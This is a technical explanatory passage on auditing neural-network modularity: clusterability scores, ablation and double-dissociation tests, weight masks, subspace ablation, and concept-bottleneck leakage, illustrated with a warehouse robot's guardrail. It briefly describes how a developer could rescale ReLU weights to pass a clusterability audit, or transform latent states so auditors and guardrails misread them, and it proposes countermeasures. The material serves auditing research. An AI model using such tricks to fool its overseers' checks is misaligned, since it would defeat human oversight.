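The normalised cut depends on some features of the weights that make no difference to what a network computes. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As with the converter and the pricer, multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the output unchanged. Suppose the "ribbon metres" unit is a ReLU. Its input is never negative, so the prices are as before, and an engineer can rescale it in either direction:

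| Version | Weight in | Weight out to ribbon price | Edge to string price | n-cut between ribbon and string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Weight in × 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.006 |
| Weight in ÷ 10 | 0.2 | 30 | 5 | 0.41 |

All three networks compute the same price for every order. In the last version, even the best division changes, and the lowest normalised cut, about 0.125, now puts the string price in the ribbon group. A developer could use this to make a network pass a clusterability test without changing its behaviour. The auditor can prevent this by fixing a convention beforehand, such as rescaling every ReLU unit so that the sum of its squared incoming weights equals the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

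Even after the scale is fixed, a connection's weight doesn't show how much the connection matters. The discount accounts for under 5 per cent of the weight in the original graph, but the signal travelling along it can be large. Two packs of string cost 8 euros, and a customer who also buys eight packs of ribbon gets 16 × 0.50 = 8 euros off, so the string is free. A guardrail could likewise depend on one weak connection that carries "worker nearby", and a clustering algorithm would cut that connection first because its weight is so small.

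In a graph built from the weights, a heavy connection from a unit that is nearly always inactive counts as much as an equally heavy connection from a unit that is constantly active. The weights alone don't determine how active each unit is, because that also depends on the inputs.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, need a different graph because their components can directly affect layers beyond the next one. The main components are neurons and attention heads, and the heads move information between positions in the text. Each component reads from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its result to it, so a head in layer 1 can directly affect a head in layer 10.

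Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well what one component writes lines up with what another reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is the writer's table of output weights, R is the reader's table of input weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two neurons, C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads in. If one neuron writes in the direction (3, 4) and another reads in the direction (4, 3), C is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Making the first neuron's weights ten times larger gives 240/(50 × 5), which is still 0.96. This removes the scaling problem, but it also means that C doesn't measure how strongly a neuron writes.

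C also has an exact chance level. If the two sides point in random directions, the average of C² is 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream (768 in the smallest GPT-2). Wang found that the coupling between heads in trained models is far from chance, both above and below it. On one of the three channels by which a head can affect a later one, 55 per cent of GPT-2's head pairs were coupled clearly more than chance and 34 per cent clearly less.

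Wang calls the pairs below chance "avoidant", and they suggest that training actively separates some components. In Pythia-160m, a small model with public training snapshots, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand steps and avoidance developed later. On the channel through which one head supplies content for another to pass on, the share of avoidant pairs rose from 7 per cent at step 1,000 to 63 per cent by the end of training.

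Wang looked for groups by keeping only the links between GPT-2's 144 heads that stood out from others of the same kind and distance, then dividing the resulting graph with an algorithm that searches for a high Q. The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a Q of 0.283. This value is not strong evidence of modularity by itself, because a search for the highest Q also finds groups in random graphs. A standard approximation gives a Q of roughly 0.27 for a random graph with the same number of nodes (133) and links (717), though it ignores differences in how many links each node has and how strong they are.

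Repeating the search with different random seeds gives better evidence that the communities are real. In all ten runs, one community contained all five of GPT-2's main induction heads, which help the model copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. Disabling that community removed nearly all of this copying ability. Because the algorithm used only the weights, this result supports weight-based maps.

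Each of the five communities spans at least eight of GPT-2's twelve layers, so dividing the model into early, middle and late layers would split all of them. Wang also notes that the map shows which channels the weights permit, not how the model uses them on particular inputs, so the problem of the ribbon discount remains.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) evaluates groups of neurons by what they do. In Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger language model, its method found thousands of small communities for behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests for both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. Some behaviours therefore rely on small groups of neurons, but on most prompts no group of that size passed.

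### Clusters by input and by effect

Even with activity taken into account, units can be grouped either by what drives them or by what they affect. In the warehouse robot, for example, two units might respond when a worker is near, one by slowing the wheels and the other by switching on a warning light. A third unit might slow the wheels when the battery is low. Grouping by what drives the units puts the two that respond to the worker together, while grouping by what they affect puts the two that slow the wheels together.

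Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call these upstream and downstream similarity, and tested whether they produce the same groups. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 units, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 per cent accuracy. They then scored every pair of units in a layer in four ways:

- Upstream, by how strongly the two units' activity varies together across images.
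- Upstream, by whether small changes to the same pixels affect both units.
- Downstream, by whether small changes to the two units have similar effects on the network's output.
- Downstream, by how much the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the other's activity.

Each measure also had a rescaled version, making eight in all. For each one, Lange and colleagues searched for the grouping of units with the highest Q. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings, as did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. Much of this mismatch was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

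An auditor therefore has to decide what "worker detection module" means before looking for one. Upstream groups are the natural choice for checking that a robot notices workers, but the auditor needs downstream groups to check which units can make it brake, and shouldn't expect to find the same units in both.

The experiment also casts doubt on Filan and colleagues' most modular results, which came from networks trained with dropout. Dropout raised Q more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. Q rose because dropout made units behave like near-copies of one another, and such copies cluster together. The copies serve as backups when training silences units at random, but a group of duplicates is not what people usually mean by a module. Lange and colleagues suggest that the same effect may explain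 why dropout makes weights more clusterable.

They also question Q's chance baseline, which comes from the study of randomly connected graphs and may not suit similarity between units. They experimented only on MNIST, which may have no modular solution.

### Scoring the division on the diagram

Most of these studies look for whatever groups a network happens to have. An auditor starts with groups that somebody else has drawn, and can score those directly:

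1. Assign every unit to its module on the diagram and compute the normalised cut of that division.
2. Use spectral clustering to find the best division into the same number of groups.
3. Compute the average for random divisions into groups of the same sizes, taking the same number of units from each layer if the modules share layers.
4. List the units that the diagram and the best division place differently.

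A diagram describes the weights well if its score is close to the best one. If it scores no better than a random division, its modules don't correspond to groups in the weight graph. Exact agreement between a diagram and a clustering is unlikely, since repeated runs of the same clustering algorithm can produce somewhat different groups. Agreement between Wang's first run on GPT-2 and the other nine averaged 0.84, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance.

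Suppose the ribbon shop's diagram groups the four units for packs and metres into a converter and the two units for prices into a pricer. The edges between them add up to 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5. The converter's volume is 16.5 and the pricer's is 4.5, so the normalised cut is 4.5/16.5 + 4.5/4.5, or 1.27. The best division, which groups the units by product, scores 0.095. The average over all 15 ways of choosing two units out of six is 1.25, so the diagram's division is slightly worse than chance.

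But this network works as its diagram describes. The converter outputs correct lengths, and the pricer turns them into correct prices. The network scores badly because the modules form a chain, so everything the pricer uses has to cross the boundary between them, and because the two price units aren't connected to each other. Filan and colleagues note the same problem with layers, which can't be modules in the graph sense because the units inside a layer aren't directly connected.

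A poor score for an encoder followed by a world model is therefore only weak evidence against their separation. The comparison is more useful for modules shown side by side in the diagram, such as LeWAM's state branch and action branch. If the best division grouped many of the action branch's units with the state branch, the auditor could start with those units when looking for work the branches share.

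Modules without trained weights, such as LeWorldModel's planner and goal cost or a hand-written guardrail, don't appear in a weight graph. The graph can show whether the encoder and the world model are entangled, but it leaves out the point where a predicted state reaches the guardrail.

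## Testing for separate functions by disabling parts

A weight graph shows which parts of a network have strong connections, but not what those parts do. Ablating a part can help reveal its function, and ablating two parts separately while measuring two functions tests for a double dissociation.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose an auditor suspects that one group of units in the warehouse robot's network detects workers and another keeps track of which aisle the robot is in. The test has five steps:

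1. Choose a separate score for each function, such as the percentage of images in which the network correctly reports a nearby worker, and the percentage in which it reports the right aisle.
2. Measure both scores in the intact network.
3. Disable group A, for example by setting its outputs to zero, and measure both scores again. Then restore it and do the same with group B.
4. Enter the four losses in a table.
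5. Repeat the measurements with random groups of the same size from the same layers.

The results might look like this, in percentage points lost:

| Disabled units | Worker detection | Aisle tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 5 |
| Group B | 8 | 30 |
| Random groups, on average | 7 | 6 |

Each group matters a lot to one function and little to the other. Disabling random groups does little harm to either function, so the size of groups A and B doesn't explain the damage. If disabling random groups had lowered worker detection by 38 points, the 40-point drop from disabling group A would show only that worker detection is fragile.

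Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, summarise such a table with a double dissociation index (DDI):

DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger side effect)

The intended losses here are 40 and 30 points, and the side effects are 5 and 8 points, so the index is 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22. It approaches 1 for a perfect dissociation. It is 0 if the larger side effect is at least as big as the smaller intended loss, so one very selective part can't make up for an unselective one.

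The test is most informative for parts that work in parallel. In a chain, such as an encoder followed by a world model, an auditor who disables the encoder has to feed the world model saved latent states, just as the pricer had to be given the true length. The wiring alone then guarantees a double dissociation, so the result doesn't show whether either module does the job it is named for.

### Disabling clusters of units

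Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used random groups as a control on a large scale. They used spectral clustering to divide the units of image classifiers into 16 clusters for the smaller networks and 32 for the larger ones, then split each cluster by layer. They disabled each resulting group by setting all weights into and out of it to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. A group that is no different from the random ones has a one in 20 chance of causing a larger drop than all 19.

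The table shows the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The rank score combines the ranks of all the clusters among their random counterparts. It would be about 0.98 by chance, and it rises when more clusters than expected rank near the top. The size score compares the average damage from disabling a cluster with the damage from disabling random groups, and 1 means no difference.

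| Network and images | Rank score, accuracy loss | Size score, accuracy loss | Rank score, differences between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 |

All five networks had more groups that caused heavy damage when disabled than chance would produce. Yet in three of them, disabling the average group did less damage than disabling a random one. The CIFAR-10 network's size score of 0.68 corresponds to about half the damage of a random group. Clustering can therefore suggest which groups to investigate, but an auditor can't assume that every group it finds is important.

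The last column comes closest to testing for a dissociation. Hod and colleagues measured how much accuracy each image class lost when they disabled a group, then took the difference between the most and least affected classes. If a group only recognised dogs, that difference would be large. In most cases the differences were no larger than for random groups, and were often smaller. The CIFAR-10 network has a high rank score here, but its average group showed much smaller class differences than random groups did.

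For each cluster, Hod and colleagues generated an image that excited its units as strongly as possible. The units in a cluster generally responded more strongly to their image than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that they respond to related visual features. The method doesn't show which features those are or what the network uses them for, and Hod and colleagues recommend it only for deciding which clusters to examine more closely.

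### Learning which weights a function needs

An experimenter can also start from a function and look for the part that performs it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with weight masks, which mark each weight as kept or removed. They found each mask as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
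3. Use examples of one function only. Keep or remove each weight at random according to its probability, and adjust the probabilities to reduce the error. A penalty lowers the probability of any weight that the function doesn't need.
4. At the end, keep the weights with a probability above 0.5 and remove the rest.

The mask either keeps a weight at its full value or removes it, because scaling weights could give the network a function it didn't have before. Inverting the finished mask removes exactly the weights it had kept, which lets us fill in the two-by-two table.

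Csordás and colleagues tried this on two arithmetic tasks, both using only the last two digits of each result. In one task, a network adds two separate pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. In the other, it either adds or multiplies a single pair, depending on an extra input, and both operations use the same number inputs and the same outputs. They trained ordinary feedforward networks and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. All of them had accuracies of about 100 per cent before masking. These are the accuracies after removing one function's weights, with the index calculated from the averages:

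| Task and network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first function | Accuracy on second function | DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions, feedforward | first addition | 20 | 94 | 0.71 |
| | second addition | 92 | 21 | |
| Two additions, LSTM | first addition | 2 | 100 | 0.97 |
| | second addition | 99 | 2 | |
| Addition and multiplication, feedforward | addition | 13 | 69 | 0.03 |
| | multiplication | 20 | 17 | |
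| Addition and multiplication, LSTM | addition | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| | multiplication | 1 | 2 | |

The networks learned the same operation twice in separate sets of weights, but relied heavily on shared weights for two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends mainly on whether two functions have the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they are similar. If that holds in larger systems, it would make auditing harder, because the modules auditors want to separate often work on the same latent state, as LeWAM's state and action branches do.

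Part of the damage in the last four rows may be due to the number of weights removed. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so removing them would probably disrupt the network more, whatever their function. The table has no control that removes the same number of randomly chosen weights, which would show how much damage to expect from the number alone.

Csordás and colleagues did check the method in other ways. They trained pairs of masks for the same function in image classifiers, and the two masks had on average 93 per cent of their combined weights in common. To confirm that the method could detect sharing, they took the network with two additions and copied the input and output weights of one addition to the other, so that both could use the same hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. Finally, they applied masks to only some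 of a network's layers. If masking had created a new function, the masked and unmasked layers should no longer have worked together, but accuracy fell only slightly in all but one case.

In the task with two additions, Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden-layer weights that one addition used but left all the input and output weights in place. Accuracy on that addition was still around 90 per cent. They suggest that the network contained several sub-networks that could each do the sum. When they also removed the input and output weights that the mask for the whole task had left out, accuracy on that addition fell to 7 per cent in the feedforward network and 16 per cent in the LSTM. A mask therefore finds one set of weights that is enough for a function, but there may be others. If an auditor disables a suspected bypass and nothing changes, the network may have been using the bypass but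 also have a backup.

Csordás and colleagues used masks to find specialisation by class in image classifiers, where Hod and colleagues had found little. Removing the weights that a CIFAR-10 network needed for only one class lowered accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by close to 100 per cent in a network with 110 layers. Accuracy on other classes fell little. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

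The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because one unit can serve several classes through different weights. Disabling the unit harms performance on all of those classes, while removing only some of its weights may harm performance on just one. The papers studied different networks, though, so this explanation is only plausible.

A mask also depends on the examples used to find it. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers on school mathematics problems, such as sorting numbers or solving equations, and then trained masks on only the easy problems. The masked networks did worse on hard problems of the same type, even though the same rules apply to both. Similarly, if part of a robot's network is identified as "collision prediction" in quiet aisles, the network may also use other parts to predict collisions in crowded ones.

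### How few connections make two networks specialise

These experiments looked for separate functions in networks with no built-in division. Béna and Goodman instead built a system from two recurrent networks and varied how strictly they were separated. Each network has 100 units, with every unit connected to every other in the same network, and sees one handwritten digit. The system has to name one particular digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. The more confident network gives the answer.

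Each network could specialise completely in its own digit, because all it needs from the other is whether the other's digit is odd or even. That is a single bit, and one connection could in principle carry it. The system can have up to 10,000 connections in each direction, and Béna and Goodman varied the fraction p that it actually had. For this design, Newman's Q has a simple formula:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

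If Q is 0.35, then 0.7 × (1 + p) = 1 − p, so p = 0.3/1.7, or about 0.176. A system with that score still has about 1,765 connections in each direction.

After training each system on the whole task, Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Bottleneck.** The output of each network passes through a layer of only five units. They retrained the connections from this layer to the output to identify one digit or the other, and measured accuracy. Without the bottleneck, even a random, untrained network passed on enough of the image for the retrained output to do very well, so the test would have shown nothing about training.
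- **Weight mask.** They found the 5 per cent of the system's weights that were best at identifying one digit, and counted how many were in each network.
- **Correlation.** They measured how similar a network's activity was across pairs of examples that shared one digit while the other could vary.

They converted each result into a score by subtracting a network's result for the other digit from its result for its own digit, then dividing by the sum of the two. A fully specialised network scores 1. A network that identifies its own digit 90 per cent of the time and the other digit 10 per cent would score (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If it identified the other digit 60 per cent of the time, it would score 0.2.

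All three measures rose as the connections became sparser, but most of the increase came very late:

| Q | Connections each way | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | Little or none |
| 0.35 | about 1,765 | Little or none |
| 0.40 | about 1,110 | Weight-mask score begins to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | about 100 | Bottleneck and correlation scores begin to rise |
| almost 0.5 | 1 | High on all three measures |

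A Q of 0.35 looks fairly modular when the maximum is 0.5. Each network has more than five times as many internal connections as there are in each direction between the two. But an auditor can infer almost nothing from this about whether the networks do separate work.

Béna and Goodman didn't disable either network and record which ability got worse, so their result isn't evidence of a double dissociation. Two of the measures also involve further training, and their values depend on choices such as how long that training lasts. The main reason to trust the result is that three quite different measures show the same overall pattern.

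The threshold of 100 connections shouldn't be applied to other systems. Béna and Goodman note that specialisation may have appeared so late because the two networks needed to exchange only one bit. A world model has to pass a detailed description of the future to a guardrail, so its designers can't limit that interface to a few connections.

Larger experiments also found that building separate modules into a network doesn't ensure that they specialise. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) compares about 20,000 models on data generated by known sets of rules, so that an ideal system would use a different module for each rule. Modular systems trained end to end did slightly better than undivided networks, but far worse than systems designed to specialise perfectly. The shortfall grew with the number of rules. Even models built to choose modules based on the right information specialised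 imperfectly.

### Functions that share every unit

Saha and colleagues argue that researchers have often missed separate functions because they disabled the wrong things. Two functions can be separable even if every unit takes part in both.

The ribbon shop can show how. Suppose an order contains r metres of ribbon and s metres of string, and a layer has two units:

first unit = r − s

second unit = r + s

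For 6 metres of ribbon and 2 of string, the units have the values 4 and 8. The rest of the network recovers the ribbon length as half their sum, (4 + 8)/2 = 6, and the string length as half their difference, (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Setting the first unit to zero changes the recovered lengths to 4 and 4, and setting the second to zero changes them to 2 and −2. Both lengths are wrong in both cases, so disabling units reveals no dissociation.

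Deleting only the ribbon's contribution from both units changes their values to −2 and 2, from which the network recovers 0 metres of ribbon and the correct 2 metres of string. Deleting only the string's contribution leaves 6 and 6, which gives 6 metres of ribbon and no string. The two lengths are completely separable, but each corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity rather than to a single unit. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would line them up with those directions.

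A rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so it can't always separate two functions. If the units carried r and r + s instead, the directions for ribbon and string would be 45 degrees apart. A general linear map, which can also stretch and skew the axes, would still separate them.

Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in recurrent networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience experiments. They focused on two tasks with little in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They froze the network's weights and fitted a map that divides its activity into one set of directions for each task and a remainder. They trained the map so that a simple readout from each set could produce the right answers for its task.

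To test the division, they transformed the network's activity with the map at every time step, set one task's directions to zero, reversed the transformation and let the network continue. They did this in networks with two kinds of unit, softplus units, whose output is never negative, and tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The double dissociation index was:

| What they disabled | Softplus network | Tanh network |
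|---|---|---|
| Units most active in one task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions found by a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

For the first row, they ranked units by how much more each unit's activity varied in one task than in the other. An automatic search for a better choice of units raised the index for the tanh network only to 0.08. Deleting directions separated that network's two tasks fairly well, but anyone who tested only its units would have concluded that the tasks were inseparable.

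This is good evidence that mixed units don't imply mixed functions, but it doesn't show that the modules on a diagram are separate. Saha and colleagues could look for a division anywhere in the activity of one undivided network, while Béna and Goodman tested whether functions followed a boundary the designers had drawn. An auditor who relied on fitted directions would be examining parts that don't appear on any diagram.

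### Whether the fitted map creates the separation

A general linear map for 256 units has 65,536 parameters, enough that fitting it might yield a combination of directions that produces a dissociation by chance. Saha and colleagues guarded against this in part by testing on 500 new trials per task and scoring the network's own answers instead of those of the fitted readouts. But during fitting they kept whichever version of the map did best on a rough substitute for the index, which could make the published values somewhat too high.

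Their most direct controls use another set of networks. These ten tanh networks receive noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal that determines which of the two to report. Disabling units or rotated directions produced almost no dissociation here, but a general linear map did:

| Disabled directions | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
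| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so accuracy should fall by at most about 37 percentage points. Disabling the motion directions lowered it by nearly that much.

Saha and colleagues then compared each fitted map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts but in random directions, which is equivalent to disabling random groups of the same size. The average index was 0.26 for the fitted maps and 0.0009 for the random ones. When they refitted the maps after shuffling the correct answers, so that there was no real function to find, the index was 0.01. A flexible map is therefore not enough to produce a dissociation in these networks.

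They didn't report these two controls for the network that gave 0.37 and 0.47. For networks trained on the 11 tasks, the best control is a comparison with pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as two tasks that require the same comparison of stimuli, one with a delay and one without. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the index for such pairs was at most 0.002 in tanh networks and 0.052 in softplus networks.

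The network receives a separate signal for each of the 11 tasks, so deleting the directions that carry one task's signal might stop the network from doing that task even if it used the same machinery as another task. The comparison with overlapping tasks is some evidence against this explanation, because those tasks also have separate signals and the method didn't separate them. Controls with random maps and shuffled answers in the same networks would still make the two main values more convincing.

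Deleting the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points (last row of the accuracy table), so the network also relied on activity that the map had assigned to neither task. An auditor who examined only the motion and colour directions would miss activity that both functions need.

Saha and colleagues also show that finding where a network represents something doesn't establish that the network relies on it. They used linear regression to find one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence and another that predicted the strength of the colour evidence, with R² values of 0.77 and 0.76. Deleting either direction changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The linear probes of LeWAM's latent state have the same limitation.

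That limitation also applies to the paper's main results for larger models. According to the abstract, content and style in vision models, and syntax and meaning in language models, separate "under subspace ablation", but the main tests measure retrieval, not whether the model loses an ability. For vision, Saha and colleagues used 100 scenes, each in 100 artistic styles, and fitted maps that divide a model's activity into content directions and style directions. For each image, they then found the 99 nearest neighbours in each set of directions.

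In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, a general linear map separated style directions from content directions. Neighbours found using the style directions shared an image's style 16 times as often as those found using the content directions. Neighbours found using the content directions showed the same scene five times as often as those found using the style directions. Sorting individual units into two groups, or fitting the linear map to random labels, gave ratios close to 1. Language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar pattern for syntax and meaning, but the method worked poorly for style in ResNets, a family of vision models.

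These results show that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not that the models use them separately. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap. To address it, they propose deleting the content directions from a vision model and checking whether it stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

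## Testing what passes between modules

Two modules that do separate work still have to exchange information, and joint training does not necessarily give the values they pass any particular meaning.

### The same behaviour with different latent states

Suppose the warehouse robot's latent state is two numbers, the robot's position along an aisle and a worker's position, both in metres. The encoder E turns the current observation into (2, 4). The world model P adds the robot's move to the first number, so for a move of 1 metre it predicts (3, 4). The cost C is a penalty of 10 if the two positions are less than 2 metres apart. In the predicted state they are 1 metre apart, so the penalty applies.

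Now take a function g that replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference:

g(r, w) = (r + w, r − w)

This function is invertible, which means that another function, g⁻¹, recovers the original numbers. Half the sum of the new numbers is the robot's position, and half their difference is the worker's. An engineer could rebuild the three modules around g:

1. The new encoder applies g to the old encoder's output, so the latent state is (6, −2).
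2. The new world model applies g⁻¹ to get back (2, 4), predicts (3, 4) as before, then applies g and outputs (7, −1).
3. The new cost applies g⁻¹ to get back (3, 4) and gives the same penalty of 10.

For any observation x, action a and latent state z, the new modules are

E′(x) = g(E(x))

P′(z, a) = g(P(g⁻¹(z), a))

C′(z) = C(g⁻¹(z))

Each g⁻¹ cancels the g before it, so C′(P′(E′(x), a)) = C(P(E(x), a)). Every plan has the same cost as before, so the planner makes the same choices, although every latent state except (0, 0) has changed. Any loss on the robot's behaviour is therefore the same for both versions. But an auditor who read (7, −1) with the old labels would think the robot and the worker were 8 metres apart, and a hand-written guardrail attached after training would compute the same wrong distance.

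The same argument works for any invertible g that the modules can compute and undo. It shows that the losses permit such a g, but not that training will produce one.

Losses on the latent state rule out some choices of g. But applying the same rotation to all of LeWorldModel's latent states doesn't change the distances in its prediction loss or the spread that SIGReg measures, so these losses can't determine which direction represents "worker nearby". A rotation of a 192-number latent state, the size LeWAM uses, has 18,336 free parameters.

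### What pins the meaning down

A penalty with a fixed formula removes some of this freedom, because it can't learn to undo g. Suppose the designers train the encoder so that this penalty matches recorded near misses. The only versions of g left are those that don't change the penalty. The formula uses only the gap between the two positions, so the encoder could still add 100 to both, and an auditor could trust the gap but not the positions. If no training loss uses the guardrail, fixing its formula doesn't constrain the latent state at all.

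A decoder turns the latent state back into an image that the auditor can inspect. The image shows what the decoder can recover from the state, but the guardrail may use the state differently. A decoder trained along with the other modules can learn to undo g, so it doesn't constrain the numbers in the state any further. If the designers instead freeze a decoder that already works, the encoder has to match it, and the state can change only in ways that leave the decoded images the same.

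Labels are the most direct remedy. If a loss compares each number in the state with a measured position, only the g that changes nothing keeps this loss at zero on the labelled examples. An extra loss of this kind also made the ribbon shop's converter produce metres.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, every value passed between the modules has a label, so researchers can measure how well labels work. An encoder predicts concepts that people have chosen, and a second module, the head, uses those predictions to give an answer. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) say that some systems that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action share this design. A language model answers fixed questions about the situation, and a rule turns the answers into a decision.

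Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one system that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies bird species from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. They trained each system in three ways:

- **Independent training.** The encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the head learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels.
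- **Sequential training.** The encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions.
- **Joint training.** Both learn at once from the answer loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ is a weight that the designers choose.

Only joint training lets the answer loss change the encoder. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Training | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
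|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | – |

On these figures, joint training looks like the best of the three methods, since it predicts bird species most accurately and its bird concepts are no less accurate. Koh and colleagues also simulated an expert who corrects the concepts. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its head had learned from true values. In a joint model with λ at only 0.01, correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse, because the head had adapted to the encoder's version of the concepts.

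### Leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the X-ray model's interface to one concept at a time. A head that received the concept's true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single value must therefore have carried a lot of information about the grade beyond the concept it was meant to represent, which is known as leakage. Sequential and independent models had errors much closer to those obtained with true values.

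Margeloiu and colleagues thought that independent training might be the only way to get the intended behaviour. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without the answer loss. They trained an encoder on handwritten digits to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They froze the encoder and trained a head to predict from its two outputs whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts would allow only 50 per cent accuracy, but the head reached 69 per cent.

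The leak occurred because the encoder output probabilities instead of yes or no answers. It might give a 9 a 0.02 probability of being a 4, and a 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both mean "no", but the difference contains information about the digit's shape that a head can learn to use.

Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 removes this leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when the encoder passed on rounded values for concepts unrelated to the answer. But rounding isn't a complete solution. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a surprising amount about the data. Rounding also removes detail that a planner needs about many quantities, such as distances.

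Another idea is to add unlabelled values to carry the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data in which the answer depended on three independent concepts, and labelled only two. They gave a jointly trained model an additional unlabelled value that could carry the third. The labelled values still leaked, and the unlabelled one didn't reliably carry the missing concept. A robot's latent state, with a few labelled numbers among hundreds of unlabelled ones, would probably have similar problems.

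### Measuring leakage

The best-tested recent measure is the concepts-task leakage score (CTL), which Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. For concept i,

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the value at the interface, cᵢ is the true concept and y is the correct answer. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, and H(y) is the average number of bits needed to specify the answer. If odd and even digits are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. A true concept unrelated to the answer provides 0 bits. If a head can use the learned value to guess correctly 69 per cent of the time, with both kinds of mistake equally likely, the value provides about 0.11 bits and the CTL is about 0.11. A companion score, ICL, measures extra information that concepts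 carry about one another.

Parisini and colleagues found pairs of models that ordinary accuracy tests can't distinguish. In one pair, which classified images of simple 3D shapes, both models had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on answers, but one had a λ of 0.1 and the other 0.01. When the heads received true concepts instead of the encoder's output, the first model's head did as well as a head trained on true concepts, while the second model's head scored 67 percentage points lower. The second model's head couldn't use correct concepts, even though its encoder and the whole system had passed their tests.

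Across eight datasets and variants, CTL's correlation with this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, correlated less strongly on all of them, from −0.06 to 0.82. It also gave high scores to models with rounded concepts and independently trained heads, which don't leak by Parisini and colleagues' definition. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) found a likely reason. In five models, 54 to 60 per cent of the squared score came from how poorly each concept's features predicted that same concept, which isn't leakage.

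CTL can also miss information spread across several values, because it examines one value at a time. The LEAK score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) covers the whole interface by comparing how well the learned concepts and the true concepts predict the answer. Estimates of information also depend on the method used. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was, and that leakage varied with the number of features and concepts.

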